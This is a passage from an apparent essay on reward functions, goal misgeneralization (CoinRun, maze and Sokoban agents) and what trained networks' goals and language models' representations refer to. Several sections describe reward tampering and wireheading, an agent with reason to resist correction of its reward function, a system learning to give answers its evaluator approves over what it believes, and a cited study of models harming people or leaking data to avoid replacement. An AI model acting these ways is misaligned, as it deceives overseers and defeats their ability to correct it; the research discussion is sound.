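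Abel and colleagues show that no reward function can express the task of acting differently in two situations, even if the designer changes the discount factor or the effects of the actions. In an informal summary, Abel and Ho go further and state that every finite environment has some division of behaviors into acceptable and unacceptable that no reward function can express. That is too strong, because in an environment with one situation and two actions, a designer can always reward whichever action is acceptable, or both.

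The problem also arises outside specially constructed cases. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four situations and three actions. In nearly all the settings they tried, Markov rewards could express only some of the sets, and the share they could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also found an efficient algorithm that either produces a suitable reward function or determines that none exists.

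Markov rewards cannot single out random behaviour either. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) explains that no such reward function makes playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only best policy. If all three moves are equally good, always playing rock is just as good as mixing them.

### Which preferences rewards can express

The computer scientist Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* holds that we can think of all goals as maximising the expected total of some reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) determined exactly what this requires. They start from preferences over *histories* (sequences of observations and actions) and over gambles between histories. They count one policy as better than another if, from some time onward, the agent would always prefer the gamble over histories that the first policy produces.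 Under these assumptions, a Markov reward function can express the agent's preferences if and only if those preferences satisfy five axioms.

| Axiom | What it requires | A preference that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Given any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent | having no way to compare justice with mercy |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | preferring coins to discs, discs to washers, and washers to coins |
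| Independence | Mixing A and B with the same third option, in the same proportions, does not change which is better | maximising coins within a limit on average energy use |
| Continuity | If B lies between A and C, some gamble on A and C is exactly as good as B | refusing to accept any risk of a collision for a coin |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same step before two futures multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor from 0 to 1, which depends only on that step | pressing a different colour at each station |

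The first four axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice. They guarantee that one can assign each history a number, its *utility*, so that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher average utility. One could then define the reward for each step as the change in utility that it brings, but that reward might depend on everything that had happened before. The fifth axiom removes this dependence. With it, the utility u of a step t followed by a history h is

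u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t)·u(h)

Here r(t) is the reward for the step and γ(t) is its discount factor, which may differ from step to step. The preferences determine the rewards except for their scale, so multiplying all the rewards by the same positive number leaves the preferences unchanged.

The button task violates the fifth axiom, which allows a shared first step to weaken or remove a preference between two futures, but not to create or reverse one. Pressing green at Y is better than pressing red if the agent pressed red at X, but worse if it pressed green at X.

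A little memory solves this problem. If the robot's description of its situation includes the last button it pressed, the designers can reward it for changing colour. So whether a Markov reward can express a goal depends partly on how much of the past the agent's description of its situation includes.

More memory does not help with the energy limit. Suppose the robot may use at most one unit of energy per run on average. A slow run collects one coin for one unit, and a fast run collects three coins for two units. The designers prefer slow runs, because always running fast exceeds the limit. Now suppose the robot rests in half its runs, using no energy and collecting no coins. If it alternates rest with slow runs, it collects half a coin per run on average. If it alternates rest with fast runs, it collects one and a half coins and just meets the limit. The designers now prefer fast runs,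 so their preferences violate independence.

Bowling and colleagues say their result neither simply confirms nor refutes the reward hypothesis. How much it restricts designers depends on whether reasonable goals can break the axioms. Circular preferences look like a mistake, but a limit on average energy use is an ordinary engineering requirement. The completeness axiom is more controversial. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that stating goals as rewards rules out values that an agent cannot compare or measure on a common scale.

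### Temporal logic, reward machines and programs

Designers can also state goals in other languages. *Linear temporal logic* adds terms such as "next", "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. It can express the button task as a rule that a red press is always followed immediately by a green one, and a green press by a red one. If we score policies by how likely they are to satisfy this rule forever, both acceptable policies score 1 and both unacceptable ones score 0.

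However, the rule gives no credit for coming close. A robot that presses the wrong button once in a million times will almost certainly break the rule eventually, so it scores 0, the same as one that always presses red. A *reward machine* avoids this by storing a small amount of information, here the last colour, and basing rewards on it. If it gives a reward of 1 for each change of colour, the robot that rarely makes mistakes scores nearly as well as a perfect one.

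Subramani and colleagues compared 17 ways of stating goals by which orderings of policies each can express. Linear temporal logic and reward machines can each express some task that the other cannot. The most expressive of the 17 are probably too hard to use for training in general. Markov rewards remain popular partly because they let efficient algorithms compute the value of one situation from the values of the situations that may follow it.

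*Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (2024) proposes representing a class of human goals as programs that take in behaviour and output signs of progress. A program can refer to events spread over time, and people can build new goals by recombining its parts. For goals that are hard to turn into a single program, the paper suggests using a probability distribution over several.

### Changing the rewards without changing the meaning

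Designers often add rewards for progress, because a learner that gets a reward only at the end may take a long time to find it. This is called *reward shaping*, and it can accidentally change the goal. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a safe way to do it in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999). The designer gives each situation s a number Φ(s), its *potential*. For a step from s to s′, the new reward is

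r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose a coin lies just beyond C in the three-cell corridor, the discount factor is 0.9, and the potentials of A, B, C and the end are 0, 1, 2 and 0.

| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 |
| B to C | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8 |
| C to the coin | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 2 = −1 |
| B back to A | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1 |

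The value of rolling right from A is still 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.81 × 1 = 0.81, even though the robot now gets −1 for reaching the coin, which looks like a punishment. The robot gains nothing by rolling from A to B and back, because that brings 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0.

The robot gains each cell's potential on entering and loses it on leaving, so the potentials along the way cancel out and only the starting potential remains. If A had a potential of 0.5, every policy's value would fall by 0.5 and the ranking of policies would stay the same. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) notes that the potential must be 0 wherever a run can end. With a potential of −3 at the coin, rolling right from A would be worth about −1.38, and the robot would do better to stay at A.

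The penalties for moving back are essential. If the designers left them out and gave a reward of 0.9 for going from A to B, 0.8 for going from B to C, and 1 for the coin, heading straight for the coin would be worth 2.43. Going back and forth between A and B forever would be worth 4.74. Abel and Ho describe a runner training for a marathon who wants only to improve on the previous day's time. The runner could keep satisfying this desire by repeatedly getting slower and then improving again, unless they also wanted to avoid getting slower.

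Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, no other kind of added reward is sure to preserve the best policy. An addition that preserves the best policy whatever the original rewards also preserves the whole ordering of policies, so for such additions it makes no difference which of the two we take as the reward function's meaning. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives a short proof. Suppose the original rewards are all 0, so that every policy is equally good. The addition must keep them equally good, so it gives every policy the same total. Adding it to any other reward function therefore changes every policy's total by the same amount, which leaves their order unchanged.

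Reward functions with the same meaning can still affect learning differently. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) shows that the benefit of shaping depends on a learner's initial value estimates. If the corridor robot's estimates start at 0 and its learning rate is 0.1, then after its first trip to the coin, its estimate for rolling right from C drops to −0.1. The estimate for rolling left from C is still 0, so next time the robot may turn back just before the coin. It has to learn more about the other steps before the shaped rewards reliably lead it to the coin.

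### Coins or counter readings

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, identified every change to a Markov reward function that preserves the order of policies in a given environment. These changes include shaping, multiplying by a positive number, and moving reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the average reward the same. The last of these has a surprising consequence for the original corridor, where rolling right at the last step led to a coin in 97% of runs, a disc in 2% and nothing in 1%.

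| What earns a reward of 1 | Average reward for the last step |
|---|---|
| Reaching a coin | 0.97 |
| Getting a counter reading | 0.99 |
| Reaching the right-hand end | 1.00 |

The value of any policy is this average multiplied by its discounted chance of reaching the end. All three reward functions therefore rank all policies in the same order. On Abel and Ho's semantics, they have the same meaning in this corridor, although one rewards coins and another rewards counter readings.

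That result is sensible if we only want to know how the robot should behave there. But two goals can recommend the same behaviour for different reasons, which this semantics does not distinguish. We could improve it by also comparing how the goals rank policies in other environments. For example, with a disc at the left-hand end and a coin at the right, a reward for coins favours going right, while a reward for counter readings favours whichever end is nearer.

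Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show how much the environment matters when inferring an agent's rewards from its behaviour. If the effects of the agent's actions change even slightly, there will be two reward functions that produced the same behaviour before the change but have different best policies after it. The same is true if the discount factor changes, unless the agent's actions never affect what happens next.

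An observer may not even be able to recover how a robot ranks policies in the original environment. If the robot always acts optimally, its behaviour usually reveals which policies are best but not how it ranks the rest. But if it makes mistakes, and chooses worse actions less often in a way that the observer can model exactly, the frequencies of its mistakes reveal the whole ranking.

Comparing goals across all environments would distinguish the meaning of a reward for coins from that of a reward for counter readings. But this works only if the reward function already has separate entries for coins and discs, and something has to make those entries refer to coins and discs. The designers' understanding can do this for a function they write, but not for states that develop inside the robot's network during training. Those states may not even match the goal the designers specified.

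Bowling and colleagues distinguish the two goals more directly, since a preference over histories can rank finding a coin above finding a disc even if the same policy produces both. They also distinguish goals about the agent's observations from goals about its designer's. If the designer can tell a coin from a disc but the robot's camera cannot, the designer's preferences can favour coins but the robot's cannot. Even if the camera can tell them apart, this approach does not explain what gives the robot one preference rather than the other.

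The robot, too, may be unable to tell from its rewards what they are for. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, consider an agent that tries to work this out. It may conclude that what satisfied its designers was the sending of the reward itself, and no observation can refute this. Every rewarded coin fits that conclusion, and so does a coin that brings no reward because someone has unplugged the counter.

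## When training leaves the object of a goal open

Researchers have built real versions of the corridor. They train an agent in an environment where several goals would earn the same reward, then test it where those goals require different actions to see which one it pursues.

### The agent that ran past the coin

The best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on 100,000 generated levels. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. Throughout training, the coin was at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall.

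When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the enemies and obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization* because the agent, unlike one that gets stuck at the first obstacle, keeps its skills in new surroundings but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

The agent did pick up many of the moved coins, because they often lay in its path. The paper *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment and found that the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent did not seek out the coin and kept moving to the right, past it, so its small advantage may come only from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

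The agent pursued the coin much more reliably when just 2% of the training levels had the coin in a random place. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that spreading coins evenly over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to go to coins anywhere. But Langosco and colleagues found that a mouse in a maze game, trained with cheese always in the upper right-hand corner, kept using the corner as a guide until training had spread the cheese over quite a large area.

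An agent can also come to pursue something that was only a means to reward. In another game, the agent earned rewards for opening chests and needed a key for each one. It trained with twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. When keys later outnumbered chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest.

### How many separating cases are enough

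Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why a few cases that separate the goals may not be enough. Suppose that in 1% of the corridor robot's runs the coin lies at the left-hand end and the right-hand end is empty. A robot that always rolls right still gets 99% of the coins. If training stops once the robot is within 2% of the best possible score, the robot is not guaranteed to learn to look for the coin.

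Their remedy uses *regret*, the difference between the best possible score in a level and the score the agent gets. The robot that always rolls right has zero regret when the coin is on the right, but a regret of 1 when the coin is on the left. An algorithm that keeps choosing the levels with the highest regret will therefore train the robot mostly on levels with the coin on the left, until it learns to go left. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent whose highest regret across a set of levels is close to zero cannot misgeneralize within that set.

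In two of their three tasks, ordinary training produced agents that pursued the wrong goal until about 10% of the levels separated it from the intended one. In the third, about 1% was enough. Regret-based methods usually needed fewer such levels, though one did worse than ordinary training in a game with keys and chests, where it estimated the best possible score poorly. These methods need a reward that favours the intended goal in the levels that separate the two goals. If the counter registers discs, a robot that collects a disc has zero regret, and no choice of levels will teach it to prefer coins.

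An agent's preferences in new surroundings can be consistent. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects of a particular colour and shape in mazes. Most agents trained on one object and then on a second. Brown and Young then gave each agent a choice between two objects, using 276 different pairs, many of which included colours or shapes the agent had never pursued.

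They tried to summarise each agent's choices by giving every object a score. If objects A and B have scores a and b, the probability that the agent prefers A is

1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

An object that scores 2 more than another should win about 88% of the time. Brown and Young fitted the scores to some pairs, then used them to predict the more popular object in others, and were right in 89.73% of cases. Training did not require the agents to be this consistent.

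Shape usually mattered more than colour. But when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line and then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. The reward did not distinguish colour from shape, so the preference must have come from the network or the learning method. There seems to be no simple rule for which feature an agent will follow.

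Brown and Young also found that preferences from the first stage of training persisted after the second. If the two objects shared a feature, the agent valued that feature more and learned less about the new feature. Reversing the order of the stages could therefore change what the agent preferred. Designers who know only an agent's latest reward function and its behavior in training may not be able to predict its goal.

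### What each account makes of the CoinRun agent

CoinRun is even harder than the corridor for backward-looking accounts, because every reward in training came with a coin, an end wall and a position at the far right. Even the strict reading of indication does not single out one of the three. Papineau's rule does, if we take the steering system's purpose to be whatever the game rewarded. The game rewarded touching the coin, so running right succeeded because there was a coin at the end. On this rule, the agent had the right goal but expected the coin to be at the end of the level, which became false when the designers moved it.

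Neander's theory gives a different result if the network was responding mainly to something other than the coin. The agent had an actor and a critic, like the program that balanced a pole. Langosco and colleagues ran the critic on 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin. Its estimates were much higher near the end of a level, but the coin made no discernible difference. If the state that drives the agent to the right also responds to the end of the level and not to the coin, the object of that state is the end wall or the far right, and the agent made no mistake when it ran past the coin.

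On Buckner's account, the state's object depends on what the state would come to track if the agent kept learning. In more levels of the old kind, running right would always succeed, so there would be no errors to correct. With the coin in random places, running to the end would often bring no reward, and the agent would probably learn to go for coins. The 2% experiment does not show this, because its agents trained on mixed levels instead of first learning to run right. Brown and Young's agents are better evidence because they learned in two stages. They kept some of their old preferences, so the CoinRun agent might develop a new state for coins and keep the old one for running right.

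On the anticipatory account, the agent's goal depends on whether it foresees a coin when it runs right. The agent's critic forecasts reward near the end wall, but its actor chooses the moves. Langosco and colleagues tested the two parts with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, yet the actor ran straight through all 114 times it reached the wall. The actor was therefore not trying to stay where the critic forecast the most reward. If the actor foresees no outcome, then on this account it has a habit of running right but no goal.

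The designers could learn more by training the same agent further with moved coins and tracking its internal states. If the state that makes the agent run to the right gradually began to respond to coins, that would support the view that the state was about coins all along. If that state stayed the same while a new one took over, it was probably about the end of the level. Neither result would persuade someone who thinks that the original training fixed the content. To test the anticipatory account, the designers would have to find a forecast of a coin inside the network, alter it and see whether the agent still ran to the right.

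Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization without referring to internal states. Their definition compares two explanations of an agent's path, that the agent is pursuing some reward from a list or that it is following a simple fixed rule. In a small grid, they calculated a probability of over 99.9% that a goal-directed agent had produced an artificial path to the goal's old position. For the path of an agent that had lost its way, the probability was under 7%. The method can also estimate which reward the agent is pursuing, but only from a list that someone has written, so it cannot identify the coin as the goal if the list contains only positions.

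### Changing the target inside a network

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines the internal workings of one of the maze agents from the earlier study. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares in the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the corner.

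The researchers studied about 5,000 mazes in which the agent had to choose between the two routes. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. Using three distances in each maze, they could predict with 82.4% accuracy whether it would reach the cheese. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after they controlled for the length of the path, so visibly close cheese seems to have attracted the agent. They conclude that the network has several goals and that its surroundings affect which one it pursues. There may therefore be no single object that the agent was after all along.

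About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids of 16 by 16 numbers. In 11 of these grids, high numbers marked the position of the cheese. To test whether the network used these grids, Mini and colleagues replaced them with those it had computed for another maze. This changed the agent's most likely move at the fork in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

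Raising just one of the 32,768 numbers could also redirect the agent, which then often headed for the corresponding place in the maze and ignored the real cheese. This worked less well for places far from the route to the top-right corner. Moving the real cheese always worked better than editing the network, so the 11 grids are probably not the only part of the network that tracks cheese.

Changing these grids changes where the agent goes, so they do more than correlate with cheese, but it is less clear that they are a goal. If someone alters a sailor's chart so that the harbour appears further north, the sailor will steer north but will still be trying to reach the harbour. Similarly, editing a number in a grid may give the agent a false expectation about where the cheese is, while its goal of reaching cheese depends on how later layers use that information.

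Another experiment by Mini and colleagues favours this reading. They computed the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese in a maze. Subtracting this difference made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, and it often behaved as though it could not see any. Adding the difference did not make the agent more likely to go for the cheese, though it might have if the difference represented how much the agent wanted cheese. On Millikan's theory, the same grids could both indicate where the cheese is and direct the agent there. Even then, the experiments with moved cheese would not show whether the agent's goal is to reach cheese or anything that looks like it.

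Later work has found internal plans as well as targets. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The agent has no separate model of the game, but for each square on the board, the researchers could read from its network which way the agent would next move onto that square and which way it would next push a box off it.

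Together, these predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. The agent extended the routes in both directions, dropped some that would not work and improved its plans if it had extra time before moving. The researchers then edited the network to make it plan a longer route than it would normally choose. The table shows how often the agent solved the puzzle by that route.

| What the researchers edited | First layer | Second layer | Third layer |
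|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own route | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| A box's route | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |

Random edits of similar size succeeded in only 4% to 34% of cases, depending on the layer and the type of route. After the targeted edits, the agent usually made the altered prediction come true. The states therefore have the direction of fit of a plan, since changing a forecast would only have made it wrong. The agent still put the boxes on the targets, so the edits changed its means but not its end. This agent is a better candidate than the CoinRun agent for having a goal on the anticipatory account, because it works out where its actions will lead before it acts.

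Researchers can sometimes read a target from a network without being able to change it. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked a language model to reach a goal square on a grid. They could estimate the square's position from the model's activations to within two steps on average, even on a 15-by-15 grid. They could also reconstruct a rough map of the whole grid. On average, about 58% of the model's wrong moves would have been right if this map had been accurate, which suggests that the model often failed because it misrepresented the grid, not because it had another goal.

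But the model's choices changed only when Arghal and colleagues edited activations in all the layers at once, and then only at certain points in the text. So the information they could read from a single layer may not be what guides the model. If the model doesn't use that information, then on a theory like Papineau's it would indicate the goal square's position without representing it.

### Reward as a rival object

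Besides the coin and the end of the level, the reward itself is always a possible object of the goal. In training, the intended outcome and the reward normally come together, but a capable agent might discover how to get the reward alone by tampering with it. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) say in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that such tampering can be seen as a kind of goal misgeneralization.

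Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, imagines a machine that receives rewards for seeing huge piles of paperclips. It could tape a picture of paperclips in front of its camera, or feed the image straight into its circuits. People call this *wireheading*, after experiments in which researchers electrically stimulated the reward centres of animals' brains.

Suppose the corridor robot can predict the results of its actions. It can collect a coin one step away, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the run. Or it can spend five steps reaching the counter and jamming it, so that the counter gives a reward of 1 at every later step and the run never ends. With a discount factor of 0.9, the second plan is worth 0.9⁵ × 10, or about 5.9. A robot that chooses the plan with the most predicted reward will jam the counter.

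Tom Everitt and colleagues describe a way to remove this incentive. The agent predicts what each plan will lead to, but scores the results with its current reward function rather than by the rewards it would receive after tampering. The effect depends on what the current function is about.

| Plan | Reward the robot would receive | Score if its present goal is coins | Score if its present goal is counter readings |
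|---|---|---|---|
| Collect the coin | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Jam the counter | 5.9 | 0 | 5.9 |

A robot that already values coins has no reason to jam the counter, because jamming it produces no coins, but a robot that values counter readings has as much reason to jam it as it did without the rule. The rule stops the robot from gaining by changing its reward function. It does not make the current function refer to coins.

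Under the rule, an agent that expects its later self to act on a changed reward function has a reason to prevent the change, even if the designers are correcting a mistake. Everitt and colleagues distinguish this agent from one that plans as though its later self will keep the present function. The second agent has no such reason to resist correction, but it may start projects that its corrected self will abandon.

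The agent's inputs can also be false. If the present function scores camera images, a picture of a coin scores as well as a real coin. Petersen discusses *utility agents*, which try to avoid this by estimating what the world is like and scoring the estimated world. A utility agent that wants paperclips gains nothing from a picture of them, since it knows the picture adds no paperclips to the world. Petersen borrows a comparison with the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which gives people any experiences they like. A learner that maximises reward would enter the machine, but a utility agent that cares about the world outside it would normally refuse.

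### Does training make agents want reward?

Alexander Turner, who supervised the study of the maze network, argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that designers should not assume that trained agents will want reward. In the methods he considers, a reward that follows an action adjusts the network to strengthen whatever computations led to that action. The network need not represent the reward. If the robot has earned rewards only by rolling towards coins, training has strengthened its tendency to do that and could not have strengthened any tendency to jam counters.

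Turner calls an agent a *reward optimizer* if it reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting the reward. The corridor robot could be tested with a choice between a coin that earns no reward because the counter is unplugged and a jammed counter that gives reward without a coin. The test works only if the robot understands both options. A robot that had never encountered a jammed counter might choose the coin because it did not know that the counter would give reward.

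CoinRun gives this argument limited support. The agent ran past coins that would have brought reward, so it was not good at getting reward in the new levels, but it could have been seeking reward in the wrong place. Its run through the end wall is better evidence, because the actor left the place where the critic expected the most reward. The actor could still have had its own, different expectation of reward.

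Critics object that some agents aim at reward because their designers built them to. In a discussion of *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, one critic cites AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable model of its surroundings and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. Nobody can build AIXI, but programs such as AlphaGo combine networks that learn from results with tree search, which also looks directly for actions that lead to reward. Turner accepts the point about AIXI in theory, and a later note to the original essay limits its argument to *policy-gradient* methods without a model of the world. These methods, one of which trained the CoinRun agent, directly adjust how likely the agent is to take each action. The argument therefore does not cover a robot that compares plans by their predicted reward.

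An agent can also learn to repeat its evaluator's mistakes without wanting reward. Friedl and colleagues prove this for systems that learn to answer questions. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the system can learn to predict, then a system that performs optimally under all conditions will give the answers the evaluator would approve, even when it believes something else. Suppose the corridor robot also has to say what it has found, and the counter rewards the answer "coin" for both coins and discs. The robot will learn to say "coin" when it lifts a disc, even if it has sensed through its gripper that the object is too light, and it can learn this without representing the reward.

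### When the agent's picture of the world changes

Even a utility agent has to describe the world in some terms, which it may later replace. Petersen points out that no agent can track every particle, so it must decide which differences matter, and that decision seems to depend on its goals. An agent that learns new ways to describe the world might then drift towards descriptions that make its goals look closer to being achieved, a kind of wishful thinking.

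Peter de Blanc described a more basic problem in 2011. An agent may define its goal in terms of the states or objects in its model of the world. If the agent then adopts a better model that lacks those states or objects, its goal no longer determines which outcomes are good. De Blanc called this an *ontological crisis*. In philosophy, an ontology is a list of the kinds of things that exist.

One approach he considered was to match the two models by how they behave. The agent looks for a translation between the new states and the old ones that preserves, as closely as possible, what each action leads to. Each new state then takes its value from the old states it matches.

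Suppose the corridor robot's old model contained only round yellow things, and its goal was to reach one. Its new model contains metal coins and plastic discs instead. If the old model predicted only that round yellow things make the counter register, coins and discs match that prediction equally well, and the robot will value both. If it also predicted that they weigh about 10 grams, coins match better, and the robot might carry its goal over to coins alone. The second result resembles Buckner's verdict on the robot with the gripper. In both cases, what the robot predicted about an object helps determine what its goal is about once it learns more.

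The AI researcher John Wentworth describes a related difficulty called the *pointers problem*. People want things to be true of the world, not merely to appear true to them. Someone who wants an atrocity in a distant country to stop does not want an AI system to hide the evidence. But people can only describe what they want in terms of their own model of the world, which includes many things they never observe directly. A designer who wants an AI system to pursue what people want must find what corresponds to those things in the system's own model.

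Friedl and colleagues set this difficulty aside by assuming that the developers and the system divide the world into the same variables. They acknowledge that without this assumption, it is unclear what an honest answer would be to a question about something that has no counterpart in the system's model. The same doubt applies to goals. If the designers think of coins as government-issued money and the robot's model contains only metal discs of various sizes, nothing in the model corresponds exactly to what the designers want.

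Sometimes the object of a goal does not exist. Wentworth asks what an AI system should do for someone who wants ghosts to be happy if there are no ghosts. On the anticipatory account, the person's wish is still about ghosts, and nothing can satisfy it. Buckner's account might imply that the person's ghost concept was really about whatever makes the noises in the attic, such as the wind, but the wind cannot be happy, so the wish still could not be satisfied. An assistant could instead try to find out why the person cared about ghosts, and perhaps learn that they wanted a dead relative to be at peace. It would then have to decide whether comforting the person served that wish or only made it seem fulfilled.

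## What language models' predictions and goals refer to

Today, an assistant that tried to find out why someone cared about ghosts would almost certainly run on a language model. Most of what such a model has learned about ghosts, or about coins and cats, comes from text. Its training starts with predicting the next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) describes this process. The network first turns each token into a list of numbers, which is the same for "bat" in "baseball bat" and "vampire bat". Each layer updates the lists using the earlier tokens, so the two lists for "bat" can differ in later layers. The network uses the final list to compute a probability for every token that might come next. Training compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next and adjusts the weights.

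### Words or the things they describe

Suppose someone writes a short log of each of the corridor robot's 100 runs, and a language model trains on the logs. If it learns them well, then after "At the end it found" it gives "a coin" a probability of 0.97, "a disc" 0.02 and "nothing" 0.01. If the writer could not tell discs from coins and wrote "a coin" for both, the model would learn to give "a coin" a probability of 0.99. When a run ended at a disc, the model's forecast of "a coin" would match the log but be wrong about what the robot found.

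Accounts based on function suggest that the forecast is about the log. Training strengthened whatever led to the right words, so by Dretske's rule the state behind the forecast has the function of indicating the next words. Papineau's rule gives the same result, because the part of the network that picks a word succeeds if the log continues with that word, regardless of what was in the corridor. Buckner's account has the same implication, since more logs by the same writer would never reveal that some of the coins were discs.

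States deeper inside the network may be about something else. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that representing the world can be a means of predicting text, as when some understanding of physics helps a model predict a physics textbook. The same could happen with the logs if they also recorded whether the object had a ridged or a smooth edge, and later whether it weighed 10 grams or 2. A model that keeps track of two kinds of object will predict the weights better than one that doesn't. It would have a state that correlates with discs, although no log contains the word "disc".

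One could still say that this state is about a pattern in the logs, where "smooth" comes before "2 grams". Dretske's 1986 test, whether a creature can learn any number of new ways to detect the same object, helps decide whether the state is about that pattern or about what the words describe. Large language models come closer to passing the test than the corridor robot does. Goldstein and Levinstein report that researchers traced the computations of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and found the same core features active for a concept in English, French and Chinese. Such a feature isn't tied to any single set of words, so it is more natural to say that the feature is about what the words describe.

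Experiments with the board game Othello provide more direct evidence of states that concern more than the next word. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a language model on lists of moves without giving it the rules or describing the board. They then trained *probes*, separate classifiers that take the model's activations as input, to tell whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time. When the researchers edited the activations to change a square's colour, the model's predicted moves changed to fit the new position. The model therefore tracks more than which move usually follows which. But the list of moves completely determines the position, so the model's state correlates as well with a certain summary of the list as it does with the position.

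Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark read the locations of cities and the dates of events from the activations of Llama 2, a model trained only on text. The locations formed a recognisable map of the world. On theories that require a representation to resemble what it represents, this suggests that the model's internal states are about places, since sentences about cities are not laid out like a map. But Goldstein and Levinstein accept that several things can share one structure, so resemblance alone does not determine what a state refers to. David Chalmers says in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that language models can represent at least the structure of the world outside language, but he finds it tricky to say whether their attitudes are mainly about words.

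### When the weights stop changing

Developers normally freeze a model's weights before releasing it. This is a problem for Buckner's theory, on which a state is about whatever it would track better as errors were corrected. The philosopher Grace Helton argues that people believe something only if they ought to change their minds when they get strong evidence against it, and that nobody is obliged to do what they cannot do. On her view, if a frozen model cannot change its mind, it also has no beliefs.

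Goldstein and Levinstein reply that models can learn within a conversation. A model asked for Marie Curie's nationality will often answer better if it is first given Einstein's and Gandhi's. Suppose a language model steers the corridor robot and receives reports from the camera and the gripper as text. It writes that there is a coin ahead, but the gripper then reports a weight of 2 grams. The model writes that the object cannot be a coin, and for the rest of the conversation it waits for the gripper's report before calling anything a coin. It has corrected itself much as the birdwatcher did after the decoy, although its parameters have not changed.

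In the next conversation, the model will make the same mistake again. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that people forget things too, but people usually remember some of their corrections. Goldstein and Levinstein also distinguish what a model currently represents in its activations from what it has stored in its weights. Learning within a conversation revises only the activations, so it can help explain what a model's current expectation is about, but not what its stored knowledge is about. The model also adjusts to whatever text it receives, so a user who wrongly insists that the disc is a coin may change its forecast too. The conversation may be too short for later prediction errors to correct that forecast.

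Another reply is that developers could train the model further. For Buckner, that possibility would be enough even if they never did. But the result depends on which training the developers choose. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) describe training that makes models less likely to harm people or leak data to avoid being replaced. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, found that later training on harmless, unrelated material could erase this effect without reducing the model's abilities. It would be odd to conclude that the model had never had the relevant value. Similarly, a surgeon might be able to alter a frog's brain so that the frog ignored pellets, but that would not show that its state had been about flies all along.

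A third possibility is that the content became fixed when training ended. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training gives a network's states functions much as natural selection does, because weights that reduce prediction errors tend to persist. They do not think it matters that training moves the weights towards lower error instead of relying on random mutations. On this view, a frozen model keeps its contents and a copy inherits them. On a forward-looking account, a state could similarly be about whatever the corrections were leading it to track when they stopped. Either version allows a frozen model to be wrong, which makes this the best of the three replies for stored knowledge. The drawback is that the corrections during pretraining led towards better prediction of text, so predicting a myth that nearly every text repeats would not count as an error.

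### What reinforcement learning adds

By Butlin's criterion, pretraining gives a model no more of a goal than AlexNet has, because the model's predictions don't affect which text comes next. Reinforcement learning changes this because the model writes a whole response before people or another AI system rate it, so an early word can be worth writing for what it makes possible later. A model that works as an agent also changes the files and web pages it will have to deal with next.

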